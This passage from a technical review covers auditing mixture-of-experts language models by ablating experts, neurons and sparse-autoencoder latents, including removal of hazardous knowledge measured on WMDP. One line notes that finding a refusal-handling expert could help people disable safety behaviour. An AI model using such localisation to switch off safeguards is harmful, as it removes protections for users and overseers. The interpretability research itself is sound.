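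Some single experts have large effects. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), the model gave "brain" a 15.6% probability of following the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious". Switching off one expert cut that to 3.9%. The drop is consistent with the expert handling medical contexts, but to show that it is specific to medicine, an auditor would also need to find that switching it off leaves predictions on other subjects mostly unchanged.

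The choice of control also matters. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) proposes a strict one. The method adds noise to a prompt, restores one expert's original contribution, and measures how much of the correct answer comes back. It then repeats this with other experts that the router picked for that prompt in the same layer. An expert counts as special only if it restores more than they do, so an auditor doesn't credit it with an effect that any active expert would have had.

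Larger sets of experts have clearer effects. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, used questions that a model answers correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. For each question, they looked for experts that received more router weight when the answer was right. They blocked those experts, about 20 out of 6,000, and asked the question again. In more than 40% of cases, the model no longer answered correctly.

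This is a strong effect for 0.3% of the experts, but the model still gave the answer in more than half of the cases. The method also works only for facts that the model recalls unreliably, which are probably the easiest to remove. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 20 experts contain 15,360 neurons, so the set still locates a single fact only very coarsely. Bandarkar and colleagues take the results as a sign that knowledge in MoE models is redundant and widely dispersed.

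They block an expert by lowering its router score so that another expert takes its place, whereas Engmann and colleagues replace the expert's output with zero. Blocking tests whether the model can manage with a substitute, and zeroing tests what happens when the contribution is missing, so the same expert could look essential in one test but not in the other.

Training can make removal more selective. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes adding experts to a model, moving hazardous knowledge into them, and then deleting them. In one setting, deletion after the relocation stage cut the score on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, from 81.8% to 62.9%. As a side effect, the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 80.4% to 78.6%. If guessing gives 25% on both tests, the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing on WMDP and about 3% on MMLU, so most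 of the measured hazardous knowledge remained at that stage. Removing domains from Monet, which was also designed for separable experts, had similarly small side effects.

Zhuo and colleagues labeled one expert as handling refusals, and Herbst and colleagues warn that locating safety-related behavior could also help people disable it.

### Neurons are finer but not always safer to remove

Single neurons can also change an answer predictably, as Transluce's "say a capital" neuron did. Zhou and colleagues found that ablating the neurons that contribute most to a domain damages MoE models, so these models rely on such neurons too.

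A comparison on GLM-4.7-Flash gives mixed evidence on whether finer units allow cleaner removal. Zhou and colleagues removed a quarter of the routed neurons, choosing those of low importance across all experts, and compared the result with that of REAP, an existing method that had removed a quarter of the whole experts. Averaged over eleven tasks, the model with neurons removed scored 71.9% and the model with experts removed scored 69.0%. Over thirteen tasks, however, the two models kept almost the same average share of the original score, at 95.6% and 95.7%. This is only indirect evidence about audits, because the aim was to preserve every ability, whereas an auditor wants to remove one.

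### Later routers respond to the change

An accurate description of an expert may not be enough to predict what the network does when that expert is removed, because later layers may choose different experts. Suppose a later layer uses the eight experts with the highest router scores, and the eighth and ninth score 0.101 and 0.100. A tiny change in the token's vector can swap them, and the layer then applies a different function.

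In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced active experts in up to three layers of Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 while the models answered multiple-choice questions. They then tried to predict how this would change the score gap between the reference answer and the highest-scoring alternative. The standard method uses gradients, which estimate the effect of a change from the slope of the output. On 24 questions, a five-step version of this method had an average error of 0.055 for Qwen3.6 and 0.122 for Gemma 4. When they held the later choice of experts fixed, the errors fell to 0.0002 and 0.0014, although the effects were still, on average, over 90% as large as before.

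The switches barely changed the typical size of an effect, but they caused nearly all of the error in predicting it. Xu and colleagues built a predictor that estimates the switches, and it cut the error by 60% to 63% on Qwen3.6 and by 22% to 47% on Gemma 4. The predictor currently takes more computation than making the change and running the model, so an auditor with access to the weights should do that instead.

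Removing a single neuron inside an expert causes the same problem, because it also changes what later routers receive. A model made of PEER layers would have far more expert selections to disturb. A dense model has no routers, so neuron-level audits of dense models avoid this problem.

### Units trained for the audit

An auditor can use learned units instead of those the architecture provides. Researchers can train SAEs on both dense and MoE models to describe a vector at one point in the network. A transcoder describes what a feed-forward layer computes by predicting the layer's output from its input, using a few active latents. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that a cross-layer transcoder also predicts contributions to the outputs of later feed-forward layers.

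Both allow removal tests. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) changes one latent's activation, calculates how the transcoder's output would change, and adds only that difference to the real layer's output. This leaves the rest of the layer's computation intact, including whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

The objection about the number of tiny experts also applies to these latents. Each latent has one vector for reading its input and one for writing its output, so a transcoder with a million latents has the same basic parts as a pool of a million single-neuron experts, except that it is trained afterward to imitate an existing layer. Zhuo and colleagues' SAEs have 1,048,576 latents per layer, with 100 active for each token. Covering all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B would give 50.3 million latents to describe, with 4,800 active per token, close to the figures for PEER. Zhuo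 and colleagues report descriptions for only one layer, and for at most a quarter of its latents.

Training also takes a lot of computation. Each of those SAEs has about 4.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 3.2 billion tokens. A full set would have about 206 billion parameters, nearly seven times as many as the model. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trained transcoders for a dense model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a dataset of 10 billion tokens using 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs. Training at this scale is worthwhile mainly if many auditors can share the result.

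Some developers now publish such tools. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team released SAEs for every layer of seven dense and MoE models. In one example, a model answering in English slipped into Chinese, and one of the most active latents was for Chinese text. Suppressing that latent removed the Chinese and kept the intended English answer. Auditors want results like this, but a single example can't show how often suppression works or what else it changes.

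### What SAEs and transcoders miss

SAEs and transcoders only approximate the model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that two released SAEs for Gemma-2 2B left about 19% and 23% of the variance unexplained on WikiText, both within the range for Zhuo and colleagues' three SAEs. Unexplained variance doesn't directly measure unexplained behavior, but the effect on behavior can be large, as Gemma 2 2B's lower benchmark scores in the Monet study show.

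Because of this gap, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes the part that a transcoder fails to reproduce as an "error node" in its diagrams. This shows the auditor that something is missing, but the error node's contribution remains unlabeled. If the auditor uses the model's own units, every contribution at least belongs to a known unit.

The latents may not match single concepts either. An SAE can split features, and it can also let one latent absorb part of another, as Zhuo and colleagues note. A latent for a general concept might stay inactive on some examples because a more specific latent covers them. An auditor who relied on the general latent would wrongly conclude that the concept was absent from those examples.

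### Whether MoE layers make this easier

It is unclear whether MoE models are easier or harder to decompose this way. The number of experts doesn't directly affect the size of SAEs trained on the token's vector between layers. Relative to the model's total parameters, Qwen-Scope's largest set of SAEs for the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B is smaller than its sets for the dense Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3-30B-A3B set has 131,072 latents per layer and about 26 billion parameters in total, slightly fewer than the model. The Qwen3-8B sets have about 19 billion parameters each, more than twice as many as the model.

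But the Qwen Team also made the SAEs for MoE models 64 times as wide as the token's vector, compared with 16 times for dense models, to capture finer detail. It used the same training procedure for both kinds of model, and almost all the SAEs ended up with very few unused latents. This shows that SAEs can be trained on MoE models, but not that they are as accurate as those trained on dense models.

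Transcoders may have more trouble, because an MoE layer's output can jump when the router swaps one expert for another, and a single transcoder would have to reproduce those jumps. Training a separate transcoder for each expert would avoid most of them, but would require 6,144 transcoders for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each expert also processes only one token in 16 on average, so giving each transcoder as many examples as one for a dense layer would take about 16 times as much text.

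MoE layers offer an auditor one advantage, which is that experts and latents can be used together. Zhuo and colleagues divide each latent's activation exactly among the experts that produced it, and Lasy and colleagues use latents to explain why the router picks an expert. An auditor could start with the experts the router picked, use the latents to describe what each contributed, and then remove an expert to check the description. Zhuo and colleagues propose this kind of check and predict that removing an expert will mainly affect the latents it dominates, but they don't test the prediction.
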